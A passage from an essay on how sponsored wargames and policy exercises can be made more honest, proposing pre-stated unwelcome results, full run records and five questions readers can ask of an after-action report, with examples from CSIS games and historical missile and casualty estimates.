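The institute wanted a report in favour of an office, so it may decline to pay for the new version, which takes a full day and could embarrass it. Many sponsors would do the same, but the official has some power because the report is worth little to the institute if she ignores it. She can say in advance that she will read only exercises that come with a dated list of unwelcome results and an account of every run. Even a small organisation can afford both. An institute that still prefers the old version can call it training or advocacy.

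Secrecy is a better excuse, but secret information is not always more accurate. Cancian and colleagues report that one air-to-air missile hit 92% of the time in secret Air Force tests but only 13% of the time in Vietnam. Before the 1991 Gulf War, secret models predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties, while private analysts using open sources correctly expected fewer. Where secrecy is necessary, a cleared auditor can hold the list and read the full record. Knowing the number of runs and whether the result matched the list would rarely help an attacker.

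An exercise with forty people can detect large effects, though its size is a fair reason for doubt. Cancian and colleagues warn that the numbers from any one of their runs are illustrations and have no statistical significance. If the office made no difference, the chance that all four groups with the office would beat all four groups with the agreement is 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose four groups out of eight. With two groups on each side the chance is 1 in 6, so the same result would be weak evidence. If the office helps only slightly, eight groups probably won't show it, and the report should describe the result as inconclusive. A single afternoon with one group can still turn up a missing phone number or a new idea.

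The hardest objection to these features is that they would make legitimation more effective, as honest reporting did for Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. A sponsor could imitate the CSIS games, with dice, an appendix and two dozen runs, but vary only assumptions that don't threaten its conclusion. No checklist rules this out, but it is harder if a sceptic helps write the scenario or an official chooses some of the assumptions to vary. Readers can protect themselves by judging each recommendation separately, since a careful exercise often makes advice it never tested seem credible.

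### A test for readers

Someone who has only the after-action report can ask five questions about its main recommendation.

1. Who could decide the matter, and was the decision still open?
2. Which result would have counted against the sponsor, and did anyone write it down before play?
3. Could the players have reached that result?
4. How many runs took place, and what happened in each?
5. Did the players try the recommendation against its cheapest rival, or did the scenario create the need for it?

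If the answer to the third or fifth question is no, the exercise gives almost no support to the recommendation, however many experts took part. The recommendation may still be right, but readers need other reasons to believe it. If the answers aren't in the report, one email to the organisers will often get them, and a refusal to answer is also informative.

The CSIS report shows why it helps to judge recommendations separately. Its advice to buy more long-range anti-ship missiles does well on the fifth question, because the players fought both with and without a large stock of missiles that could hit ships, and China did much better in the runs without it. Its advice to strengthen deterrence fails the third question.
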